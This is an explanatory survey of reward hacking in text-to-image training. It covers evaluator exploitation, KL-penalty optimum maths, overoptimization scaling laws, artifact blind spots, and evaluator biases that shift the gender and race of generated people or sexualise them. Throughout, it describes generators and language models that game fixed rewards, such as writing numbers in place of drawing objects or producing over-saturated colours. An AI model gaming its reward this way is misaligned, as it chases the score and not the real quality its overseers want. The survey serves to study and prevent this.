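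In a deliberate stress test, Yang and colleagues trained the small Pixel MeanFlow model on FID and the Inception Score with a learning rate 100 times higher than usual. The Inception Score rewards images that Inception classifies confidently and that cover many classes. The resulting images had unnatural colours and obvious defects, and the six-network average rose to 50.66, but FID was 2.09, still better than the starting model's 3.31.

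Yang and colleagues also ran a human study in which 17 people cast 2,929 votes. For each vote, a person saw two grids of nine images from the same ImageNet class and chose the one with higher visual fidelity, or a tie. For all three types of generator, people preferred the trained version to the starting model. But they still preferred real photographs to the study's best generator, even though its FID of 0.77 was less than half that of real images. The generator's six-network average, 1.89, correctly ranked it below real photographs.

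Every trained model in the human study used SigLIP 2, Inception and MAE together. The study therefore supports the training method in general, and it shows that FID is wrong about real images. It doesn't test whether people prefer the model trained on Inception alone to its starting point, or whether they prefer the model trained on SigLIP 2 to both of those.

### GPIC's rule on DINOv2

Benchmark designers can discourage this overlap in advance. *GPIC* (Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues, 2026) grades generators with a Fréchet distance based on DINOv2 features. Under its rules, training with DINOv2 features, or directly on this distance, is "strongly discouraged and must be disclosed", and the results count as non-standard.

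They give two reasons. DINOv2's training images may overlap with GPIC's test images, and a DINOv2-based loss trains the generator to match the same features used for grading. An improved score could therefore reflect better images or only a closer fit to the metric, so DINOv2's lead of less than one point over LPIPS in the comparison on GPIC is weak evidence that it is the better loss.

GPIC also compares generated images with a million test images kept out of training. FID on ImageNet usually uses the training images as the reference, so it can fail to detect a generator that has memorised them.

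Chandrasegaran and colleagues chose DINOv2 partly because real ImageNet photographs still scored better on the DINOv2-based distance than every generator they tested, including some trained with DINOv2 features. But using a newer network does not guarantee that real images will score better. When Yang and colleagues included MAE in the training loss for the largest Pixel MeanFlow model, the model's MAE ratio fell to 0.35, even further below real images than its Inception ratio of 0.46.

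### Held-out evaluators and human raters

A sound check needs an evaluator that was not used in training, and preferably several from different families. Yang and colleagues did not use CLIP in training, but it is not fully independent of SigLIP 2, since both were trained to match images with text. For the model trained on SigLIP 2, the DINOv2 and MAE ratios are better evidence, and they fell from 10.13 to 4.27 and from 13.81 to 9.09, respectively. However, the ratios for Inception and ConvNeXt, which were also held out, rose.

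The developer also has to avoid using the held-out evaluator to choose the checkpoint or the sampling settings. Otherwise, the final test needs yet another evaluator. *Drifting Preference Optimization for One-Step Generative Models* (2026) lists the rewards used for training separately from the metrics used only for evaluation. It also uses a vision-language model to compare pairs of images, with instructions not to prefer one merely for being sharper, glossier or more saturated. If the held-out scores fall while the training reward rises, the model being trained may be exploiting the reward.

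Two automatic judges can agree and still share an error, so people have to check them too. *UniGenBench++* (2025) compared a human ranking of text-to-image models with rankings by judges from two different families, and each judge's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the human one. This is good evidence for using either judge to compare the models in the test, but training a new generator on one of the judges could make that judge rank it differently than people would.

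Human raters who see nine images at a time can notice a distorted face, but they can also miss problems, such as a generator no longer producing some rare kind of picture. To detect such a loss, researchers need to measure variety across thousands of images, using features that had no role in training the generator.

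## How training exploits a fixed evaluator

An evaluator can agree with people about nearly every ordinary image and still be a poor target for training. An ordinary test averages over the images a generator already produces, so a large error on a rare kind of image hardly affects the result. Training makes high-scoring images more common, including those that score well only because the evaluator overrates them. Since the evaluator's weights never change, it continues to overrate these images as they become more common.

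Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a mild and a serious form of this problem. In the mild form, the error in the score is random. Suppose that quality varies between images with a standard deviation of 1 and the error with a standard deviation of 0.5, both following a bell curve. Among images that score 3 points above average, the expected quality is

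3 × 1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 2.4

points above average, and the other 0.6 is error. The score exaggerates the improvement, but images with higher scores are still better on average. If this were the only problem, a developer could raise the score indefinitely without making the images worse.

The serious form of exploitation occurs when training leads to outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from. For example, if the longer answer was usually better in a text reward model's training data, the model keeps giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping. A reward model for images could do the same with bright colours if its training data included no pictures that were far too bright. Quality can then fall while the score rises. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) calls a reward hackable if a model that maximises it can end up worse, by the true measure, than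 the model it started from.

### The best distribution under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, it is possible to calculate exactly where training would end if it reached the optimum.

For one prompt, let p₀(x) be the probability that the original model produces image x, and p(x) the probability that the trained model does. The developer maximises E[s(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀). To find the best p, define a new distribution

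p\*(x) = p₀(x) · exp( s(x)/β ) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives s(x) = β · [ log p\*(x) − log p₀(x) + log Z ]. If we substitute this into the objective, the terms with log p₀ cancel:

E[s] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀) = β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p\*)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on p. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when p = p\*, so the objective is highest there.

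For any two images, Z cancels and leaves

p\*(x₁) / p\*(x₂) = [ p₀(x₁) / p₀(x₂) ] · exp( (s₁ − s₂)/β )

If the original model was equally likely to produce either image, the trained model produces the higher-scoring one exp(Δs/β) times as often as the other, where Δs is the difference in score. With a difference of 0.5, this ratio is about 2.7 when β = 0.5, 148 when β = 0.1 and 22,000 when β = 0.05. He and colleagues point out that the ratio does not depend on why the scores differ. If the worse image scores 0.5 higher and β = 0.1, it becomes 148 times as common as the better one. The same applies to any feature with a slightly higher score, including the apparent sex or skin colour of the people in a picture.

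The formula also shows how a very accurate evaluator can mislead training. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 images from the original model are equally good and correctly score 5.0, while the other one is flawed but scores 5.5. The evaluator scores 99.9% of these images correctly. Yet at the optimum, flawed images rise from 0.1% of the output to 13% with β = 0.1, and to 96% with β = 0.05.

The formula multiplies the original probability, so the flawed kind would become even more common if it had started out less rare. A KL penalty therefore works best against strange outputs that the original model almost never produced, and gives much less protection against flaws that were already common.

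### Hidden patterns, visible shortcuts and lost variety

Some changes that raise a score are invisible to people. FuseDream's attack, for example, raised a photograph's CLIP score through tiny changes to its pixels. A generator can learn such patterns too, as happened with the global loss in StyleGAN-NADA. But even a deliberate attack can leave visible traces when it changes a generator's weights. Clark and colleagues trained a generator so that a frozen ImageNet classifier would label its pictures of mice, dogs and bears as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but gained cat-like textures, which suggests that the classifier relies heavily on texture.

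Visible shortcuts raise the score through changes anyone can see but the evaluator rewards or ignores. After Clark and colleagues trained a generator on human-preference scores, it sometimes drew richly detailed pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. They also rewarded images for being hard to compress, and prolonged training produced harsh, fine-grained textures and an octopus with more than eight arms. Compressibility can be measured exactly, so this failure came from the choice of what to measure, not from measurement error.

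The type of reward influences which shortcuts a model learns. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that training on human-preference scores often leads to recurring styles, colours and templates. Training on rewards that a program can compute, such as whether the right objects are present, usually damages the images more, leaving backgrounds missing or simplified and structures repeated.

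In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator only on CLIP and tracked four scores during training. CLIP and ICT measure how well an image fits its text, while HPS and HP predict human preferences. The second column shows how often each score agreed with people on two sets of image comparisons.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Change after 200 steps | Change after 400 steps |
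|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used in training) | 60.3% | +3.40% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 87.6% | +0.26% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 72.9% | −0.08% | −2.78% |
| HP | 88.5% | −0.05% | −4.38% |

Nearly half of the increase in the CLIP score came in the first 200 steps, when the preference scores barely fell. They fell much more after that. By the end, the images probably matched their prompts better, since ICT also rose, but looked worse. When Clark and colleagues trained on CLIP, the score also kept improving, but image quality declined after many steps.

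Ba and colleagues argue that evaluators with low agreement are easier to exploit. The CLIP run fits this, though it can't show that a better evaluator would have been harder to exploit. They also blame the use of one target score for all prompts, because some prompts allow higher scores than others. In the loss they give, C − s, the target C is a constant with no effect on the gradient, so changing it would not change the training and it can't be the cause. Their underlying concern is still reasonable, because once the images for a prompt are as good as the generator can make them, any further increase in their score has to come from the evaluator's errors.

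Training can also destroy variety while every single image still looks good, as in Flow-GRPO's PickScore run without a KL penalty.

### The collapse lemma and the dispute over its cause

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that variety disappears at the optimum if there is no penalty. The reasoning is simple. A model's average score can't exceed the score of the best possible image, and it reaches that score only if the model produces nothing else. Suppose three images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Producing each a third of the time gives an average of 0.8, while always producing the first gives 0.9. Their lemma states the same for all possible images:

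p\*(x) = δ(x − x_best)

where x_best is the highest-scoring image for the prompt and δ means that all the probability lies on it. The formula with the KL penalty leads to the same result as β approaches zero, because the ratio between the best image and any other then grows without limit.

The lemma allows a different image to score highest for each prompt. If the evaluator's score does not depend on the prompt, as with the aesthetic predictor, a single image can score highest for every prompt.

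The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that a single image has the highest score. If several images tie, any mixture of them is optimal. A pass-or-fail reward, like the one Xue and colleagues tested with DanceGRPO, creates many ties, so the lemma does not imply collapse there, but such a reward doesn't encourage variety either. Real generators also have a limited number of weights and train for a limited time. Even so, Jena and colleagues found a severe loss of variety in practice. After a generator was trained on PickScore with DRaFT, its images of an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn lost the variation in pose and background that the original model had produced.

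Clark and colleagues had seen the same collapse and written that it "points to deficiencies in existing rewards". Jena and colleagues present the lemma as a correction, arguing that collapse is an unavoidable result of maximising an expected score rather than of flaws in the rewards.

The lemma explains why one of Clark and colleagues' remedies failed. They randomly switched off parts of the aesthetic predictor during training, up to 95% of them, so that the generator could not rely on any particular weakness, but the images still became nearly identical. Jena and colleagues show that the average score over all these random versions is itself a fixed score with its own best image.

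The lemma proves less than they claim, however. If an evaluator measured exactly how much people like each picture, a generator trained on it without a penalty would still answer every request for a lighthouse with the same excellent lighthouse. Jena and colleagues are right that no improvement to the evaluator could prevent this, because the objective averages the scores of single images and doesn't reward differences between them. But the lemma doesn't show that the highest-scoring image is bad. Clark and colleagues are right that if that image has garish colours or an extra arm, the evaluator overrated it, and a better evaluator would have chosen a different one.

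The disagreement is also partly about words, since a reward that ignores variety could itself be called deficient. Clark and colleagues tried to increase variety by also rewarding differences between images in the same batch, measured in pixels or with LPIPS. The lemma doesn't cover such a reward, because the reward depends on more than one image. A large weight on the LPIPS term made the images more varied, but it also made them overly stylised and lowered their aesthetic scores.

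*Explore or Converge?* (2026) traces reward hacking to another cause, which is applying the same reward to every denoising step even though early and late steps do different work. This may affect how quickly a generator finds a shortcut, or which one it finds first. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the lemma depends only on the finished images and their scores. The same image has the highest score however training divides the reward between steps.

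### How far a reward model can be trusted

The lemma describes the end of training, but developers usually stop much earlier, ideally when true quality peaks. Researchers studying language models have tried to predict where that peak lies.

Gao and colleagues needed so many judgements that collecting them from people would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and 90% of these labels were used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and checked the result with the gold model. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

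They measured the distance from the original model as d = √KL. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. When they instead generated n answers and kept the one with the highest score, it followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.5 in the first formula. The gold score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, which is a KL divergence of 7.4. By a divergence of about 55, the whole gain has disappeared. If a better reward model lowers b to 0.4, the peak rises to 1.79 and moves to a divergence of about 20. In the experiments, a was nearly the same for reward models of all sizes, while b fell steadily as they grew. Larger reward models therefore allowed more training before quality declined.

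Gao and colleagues tested the second formula more strictly. They chose it using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

A larger language model did not exploit the reward model more. The 6-billion-parameter model began with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter model and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The amount of data used to train the reward model mattered more than the size of the language model, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing.

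*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the first formula also fits methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without a frozen evaluator, whenever training optimises heavily against limited data on human preferences.

Gao and colleagues had varied the number of comparisons but found no clear law for its effect. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

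√( min( log M, K ) )

The smaller of K and log M limits the achievable gain. While K is below log M, the model could safely move further from its starting point. Beyond that point, the comparisons contain too little information to guide the extra movement, and the model risks exploiting errors. The limit on divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by a factor of √2, or 41%.

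The experiments tested the part of the law that concerns M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and it fitted slightly better when the labels contained random errors. The evidence for the square root was clearer with the larger reward models. The results firmly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are less decisive about the exact formula. The labels came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people, and the tests selected or reweighted existing answers without training a language model.

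Neither law has an established counterpart for image generators. If the newer one applied, doubling PickScore's 583,747 comparisons would raise the achievable gain by only a few per cent. But the law assumes that developers choose the pairs to compare without knowing which outputs are good, so it doesn't predict how much they could gain from a small set of comparisons aimed at a known weakness.

Studies disagree about how a KL penalty affects this limit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping early, since the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without it, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* likewise found that image generators with and without the penalty showed similar faults once they reached similar rewards. But Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 on GenEval both with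 and without the penalty, and image quality was much better with it. The penalty can therefore do more than slow training down, at least in some set-ups.

### Janus-Pro trained on four rewards

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison of how different rewards fail in image generation, in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the one-billion and seven-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, a model that both interprets and generates images. In separate runs, the reward came from HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a multimodal model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, or a mixture of HPS and Grounding DINO. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps, although the scores of the smaller model trained on HPS began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

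| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetic score | Correct objects, match to the prompt | Vivid, over-saturated colours |
| Object detector | The detector's own score | Human preference, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
| Multimodal judge | The judge's own score | Human preference, aesthetic score, DeQA | Simple scenes centred on the objects |
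| HPS and object detector | Both, more moderately | No clear overall decline | Still over-saturated |

Scores from PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward, which were not used in training, did not improve consistently in any run. This is the strongest sign in these results that much of the gain was specific to the training reward. Combining two rewards reduced the damage, but the mixture still pushed the images towards the bright colours that HPS scores highly.

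Hong and colleagues found structural artifacts under all four rewards, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, overlapping outlines and a human body with a bear's head. They call these artifacts a systematic blind spot in current rewards.

One test of whether evaluators penalize artifacts used 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but people had identified artifacts in only one. An evaluator received one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

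| Evaluator | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA, an image-quality network | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Multimodal judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
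| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

With 202 pairs, the standard error is about 0.035, so HPS did no better than guessing. It had matched people's choices 72.9% of the time in Ba and colleagues' test on ordinary comparisons. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA did significantly worse than guessing, so training on either could favour flawed images. The object detector and the multimodal judge mostly gave both images the same score, and equal scores don't discourage the flaw.

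The result for DeQA also limits what its scores for Flow-GRPO can show about image quality, since DeQA can evidently miss an extra limb.

The rewards seem to have failed to remove faults that Janus-Pro already had. This weaker claim fits Hong and colleagues' measurements better than their description of the artifacts as a loophole that the generator exploits. On EvalAlign, an automatic test of whether images are faithful to reality, the original small model scored 0.764. After training with the four rewards it scored between 0.756 and 0.784, so faithfulness changed little. This fits the formula for the KL penalty, under which training doesn't change the relative frequency of two images that get the same reward. The penalty therefore gives little protection against faults that were already common.

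The over-saturated colours are a clearer case of exploitation. They became more common as HPS rose, and in the larger model they came with a measurable loss of realism.

### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues then built an evaluator for this blind spot, called ArtifactReward, from only about 200 example images. It uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a frozen vision-language model, and asks whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" as a share of the two possible answers:

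s = p(no) / ( p(yes) + p(no) )

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 and "no" a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.75.

The researchers improved the question and left the model's weights alone. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Start with a simple question about artifacts and test it on the labelled images.
2. Collect images that the model classified wrongly.
3. Have a language model suggest why the question failed and write new versions.
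4. Keep the versions that predict the labels best, and repeat.

One resulting prompt tells the model to look for irregular lighting, badly placed objects and blending errors, and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward had the highest accuracy of the nine evaluators on the paired test, at 0.80, though any overlap between the test pairs and the images used to tune the prompt would inflate that score.

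They added ArtifactReward to each of the four training rewards and to T2I-R1, an existing method that combines four rewards. The next table shows results on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the images. The overall WISE score weights consistency with the prompt at 70%, realism at 20% and aesthetic quality at 10%. Each arrow runs from the result without ArtifactReward to the result with it.

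| Training reward | Realism, small model | Overall, small model | Realism, large model | Overall, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.355 | 0.278 | 0.547 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.359 → 0.380 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.451 → 0.488 |
| Object detector | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.329 → 0.382 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.469 → 0.494 |
| Multimodal judge | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.370 → 0.396 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.485 → 0.512 |
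| HPS and object detector | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.379 → 0.401 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.516 → 0.523 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.392 → 0.404 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.516 → 0.535 |

Even without ArtifactReward, every reward improved the small model on WISE, so imperfect rewards can still be useful. The large model started higher and had less to gain. Training it on HPS lowered its realism and overall score, while the other rewards left its overall score about the same or raised it.

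Adding ArtifactReward improved realism and the overall score in all ten comparisons. The aesthetic grade often fell, for example from 0.612 to 0.547 for the small model trained on HPS, probably because the colours became less intense. On EvalAlign, the same model's score rose from 0.757 to 0.930. Scores also rose in most cases on a third benchmark, which uses two other fine-tuned judges, although the overall score of the large model trained on HPS and the detector fell from 1.0156 to 1.0152.

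The judges in these benchmarks had no part in training, but they are all automatic, and the paired test showed that automatic judges can badly miss this kind of fault.

ArtifactReward is also a fixed evaluator, and it scored the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs. Longer training could make the flaws it misses more common.

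## Errors and social biases passed from evaluator to trained model

A trained model can inherit an evaluator's faults even when training works as intended, because the evaluator scores some kinds of ordinary image higher than others. Inheritance differs from exploitation, which makes rare, overrated images common. Each image from the trained model can look excellent on its own, and the fault may appear only when someone compares a few hundred of them or asks for a kind of picture that the evaluator scores low.

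HPSv3, the preference model built on a vision-language model, shows how this can happen. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) rewrote 300 photograph captions to include qualities that raters normally mark down. For a prompt requesting a noisy picture with poor lighting, HPSv3 gave 0.17 to an image that followed the prompt and 11.56 to a conventional image that ignored it. They chose this example to make their point, but Munch's painting *The Scream* also scored only 5.23, while attractive AI-generated images can score between 10 and 15.

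Guo and colleagues don't regard this as a technical failure, since HPSv3's developers trained it to predict general taste. Nearly 89% of its annotators were between 18 and 40 years old, and the developers kept only pairs of images on which annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence. Pictures that divide opinion therefore had little influence on the score. The repeated faces in text-to-3D objects may have a similar origin in the diffusion model's ordinary bias towards front views.

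### Word order and attributes

CLIP can give a high score to an image that contains everything in the prompt but in the wrong arrangement. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) measured this with 400 hand-made examples. Each has two photographs and two captions with the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The table shows how often people and one common version of CLIP matched them correctly.

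| | Right caption for both images | Right image for both captions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| CLIP | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

CLIP did worse than guessing in the second column, and insensitivity to word order could explain why. If both captions had the same embedding, the same image would score higher for both, so CLIP would always be right for one caption and wrong for the other. The second column matters most for training an image generator, because the reward compares different images for the same prompt. For a captioning model, the first column matters more, because the reward compares different captions for the same image.

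Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. For each picture, a model chose between a correct caption and one with two parts swapped. When attributes were swapped, as in "the open cat and the crouched door" for a picture of a cat crouching near an open door, CLIP was right 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For relations between objects, it scored 56% on positions and 61% on verbs. CLIP had scored 87.2% in Hessel and colleagues' test, where the wrong caption contained a different noun.

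BLIP, the network ImageReward is built on, scored 88% on attributes but only 66% on positions and 56% on verbs. For an image of a horse eating grass, it assigned a probability of 81% to "the grass is eating the horse".

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the problem to contrastive training, which rewards a model for finding the right caption among many. A batch rarely contains both "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so a model can usually find the right caption just by recognising a horse and grass. In standard retrieval tests, most models did only slightly worse when the researchers shuffled the words of every caption.

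The captioning model trained with a CLIP reward clearly picked up this error, since it wrote ungrammatical captions. The evidence for image generators is less clear. StyleGAN-T, which was trained partly on CLIP similarity, often attached attributes to the wrong objects, but it also used CLIP's text network to encode the prompt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues suspect that encoding prompts with this network causes similar errors in other generators.

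The 2022 figures don't show how well newer evaluators would do, because many of them process the image and the prompt together. But *CriticHack* found a related mistake in robotics experiments in 2026, when Robometer scored opening the wrong drawer almost as highly as opening the right one.

### Written words and counting

Words written in a picture can make CLIP misclassify it, which *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) calls a typographic attack. When a photograph of a meerkat had the word "iPod" written across it eight times, CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that dollar signs added to a picture of a poodle similarly made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

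These probabilities show how much a written word can add to a reward. Their ratio is about 480, whose natural logarithm is 6.2. If CLIP multiplies its cosines by 100 before comparing them, the cosine for "iPod" was 0.062 higher than the one for "meerkat". A good match between an image and a caption scores only about 0.3, so this gap could strongly influence training.

Black and colleagues used DDPO to train an image generator on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, with a reward based on LLaVA's description of each image. The generator learned to write text that resembled the number instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

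The result is an example of exploitation, since the generator did not tend to label its animals before this training. It shows that writing the number was an easier way to raise the score than drawing the right number of turtles, but it doesn't measure how well LLaVA counts. An object detector should be harder to exploit this way because it detects the animals themselves, and Flow-GRPO did improve counting with one.

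### How human choices change CLIP's biases

Social biases can enter an evaluator from the web data used to train CLIP or from the human choices used to fine-tune it. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reported units in CLIP that linked terrorism with Islam and immigration with Mexico. These links don't show how CLIP would score two otherwise similar pictures, so later studies compared the scores directly.

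Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, generated pictures of men and women from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, such as baking or reading. They scored each picture against a prompt that mentioned "a person" and the ethnic group but not the gender. The gap is the average score for men minus the average for women, in standard deviations:

| Evaluator | Gap between men and women |
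|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 |
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 |
| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 |
| PickScore | −0.12 |

The other three evaluators are fine-tuned versions of CLIP, so the large gap in HPS v2.0 came from fine-tuning. In the public data behind HPS v2.0, annotators more often chose pictures of men for 18 of the 26 activities with enough comparisons. In PickScore's data, users more often chose pictures of women for 11 of 18. If each activity is treated as a coin toss, 18 of 26 is borderline significant and 11 of 18 could easily be chance. HPS v2.1 was trained on unreleased data, so outside researchers can't check why its gap has the opposite sign.

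Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) report in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* that human choices also introduce a preference for attractive faces. They told 47 people that a set of faces was AI-generated, although half were real photographs, and asked them to rank the images. Among the real photographs, people tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive. They did so even when the instructions mentioned only image quality, but the effect was stronger when the instructions were to rank by aesthetic preference. People rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so the ranking may have influenced the ratings.

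The same bias appeared in the reward models. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 photographs to strengthen or weaken each of 40 facial attributes. Attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from HPS v2.1, PickScore and HPSv3, at 0.68, 0.64 and 0.52. The correlation was 0.30 for ImageReward, perhaps because its annotators' instructions emphasized personal taste less. For ordinary CLIP, attractiveness was not among the five attributes with the strongest correlations.

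The edits may have changed image quality too, so Mannering and colleagues also tested HPSv3 on two sets of unedited photographs. The correlation between its scores and attractiveness was 0.35 in both.

### Matched faces and employment statistics

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, examined a wider range of prompts, which described people with positive or negative words, such as "friendly" or "dishonest", or named an occupation. They used three existing collections of matched pictures, which are similar except for the race and gender of the people shown.

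HPS and ImageReward generally ranked pictures of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even for negative descriptions. CLIP generally ranked pictures of Black people last. VQAScore, which relies on a vision-language model, ranked pictures of White people highest for positive descriptions but much lower for negative ones. Some of the pictures being compared also differed in details such as earrings, facial hair or background.

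Occupations produced the largest gender differences. On one collection of faces, they accounted for an average of 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gaps. The gaps also followed US employment statistics, though unevenly. Men scored higher for mostly male occupations and for a substantial number of mostly female ones. Women often scored higher for mostly female occupations, but not for mostly male ones.

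The correlation with employment suggests that these evaluators score a picture of a nurse or a builder on how typical it is as well as how good it is. The effect was weaker in pictures that showed uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because these gave clearer evidence of the occupation.

This complicates Cai and colleagues' finding that ethnic differences in the scores were small. Averaged over everyday activities, the HPS v2.0 scores implied a slightly smaller share of White people than an even split. The two studies used different pictures, prompts and measures, so an evaluator's average bias on one set of prompts may not predict its bias on another.

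### From a small score gap to a large shift

Even a small difference between two groups' scores can have a large effect on how often the trained model generates each group. At the optimum under a KL penalty of strength β, training multiplies the ratio of their frequencies by exp(Δs/β), where Δs is the difference in score. This also holds when scores vary within each group, as long as the two score distributions have the same shape.

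For a generator that draws men and women equally often before training, the table shows the share of images with the higher-scoring gender after training. One case has a score gap between genders like that of HPS v2.1 or PickScore, and the other has a gap like that of HPS v2.0. Both β and the gaps are in standard deviations of the score.

| β | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 65% |
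| 0.2 | 62% | 95% |
| 0.05 | 88% | over 99.9% |

With a weak penalty, a gap too small to notice in individual scores can nearly remove one group. The result also depends on the proportions before training. If a generator already draws 80% of nurses as women, the ratio of women to men is 4 to 1. A gap of 0.1 in favor of women with β = 0.2 multiplies that ratio by 1.65, which raises the share of women to 87%. A neutral evaluator, with a score gap of zero, would leave the share at 80%.

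Real training rarely reaches this optimum, so the percentages are not forecasts.

### Sexualised images after noise optimisation

Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured what happens when a program raises these scores. They used ReNO, a method that leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adjusts the starting noise for each image. At each of 100 steps, it follows the gradient of

K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, p), p)

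where ε is the noise, p is the prompt, G is the generator and R is the reward. The term K keeps the noise close to the kind the generator normally receives. Setting λ = 1 raises the reward, and λ = −1 lowers it.

The experiments in *Bias at the End of the Score* used three one-step image generators: SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α. The rewards were PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, CLIP and the aesthetic predictor. A control reward, called Incompression, depended only on the amount of fine detail in the image. The paper's main text describes it as encouraging detail, but the formula in the supplement penalises detail. Either way, the control was not trained on pictures of people, so it gives some idea of how much the images change when the noise is optimised for an unrelated purpose.

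To test for sexualisation, the researchers used prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". They varied the person's gender, race and activity, and none of the 35 activities or settings was explicitly sexual. A separate classifier rated each image before and after optimisation, and any image rated above the lowest level counted as sexualised. The researchers also measured what share of the visible person was bare skin below the face.

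PickScore had the largest effect, raising the rate of sexualised images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men across the generators. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women as for men. With the same prompt, some women who were fully dressed in the original image appeared with less clothing or in sexualised poses.

Sexualised pictures may score well because of PickScore's training data. Abdel Magid and colleagues note that an earlier investigation had found child sexual abuse material in this dataset. But they did not trace the high scores to particular training examples, and the pictures might also score well for another reason, such as their composition.

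### Changes in race and gender

The test for changes in race used prompts for 15 occupations, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital", without mentioning race or gender. The generators rarely produced varied people from these prompts, so the researchers first searched for starting noise that would give, for example, an Asian female doctor. They then optimised that noise for each reward and checked whether the person's apparent race had changed.

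The table is based on 147 images that started as Asian, 461 as Black, 78 as Latino and 1,114 as White. The average gives the three non-White groups equal weight.

| Reward | Asian to White | Black to White | Latino to White | Average | White, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 93.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| ImageReward | 83.7% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 76.1% | 96.7% |
| CLIP | 40.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% | 36.2% | 86.6% |
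| PickScore | 30.6% | 8.0% | 24.4% | 21.0% | 78.4% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 15.6% | 5.7% | 38.5% | 19.9% | 63.6% |
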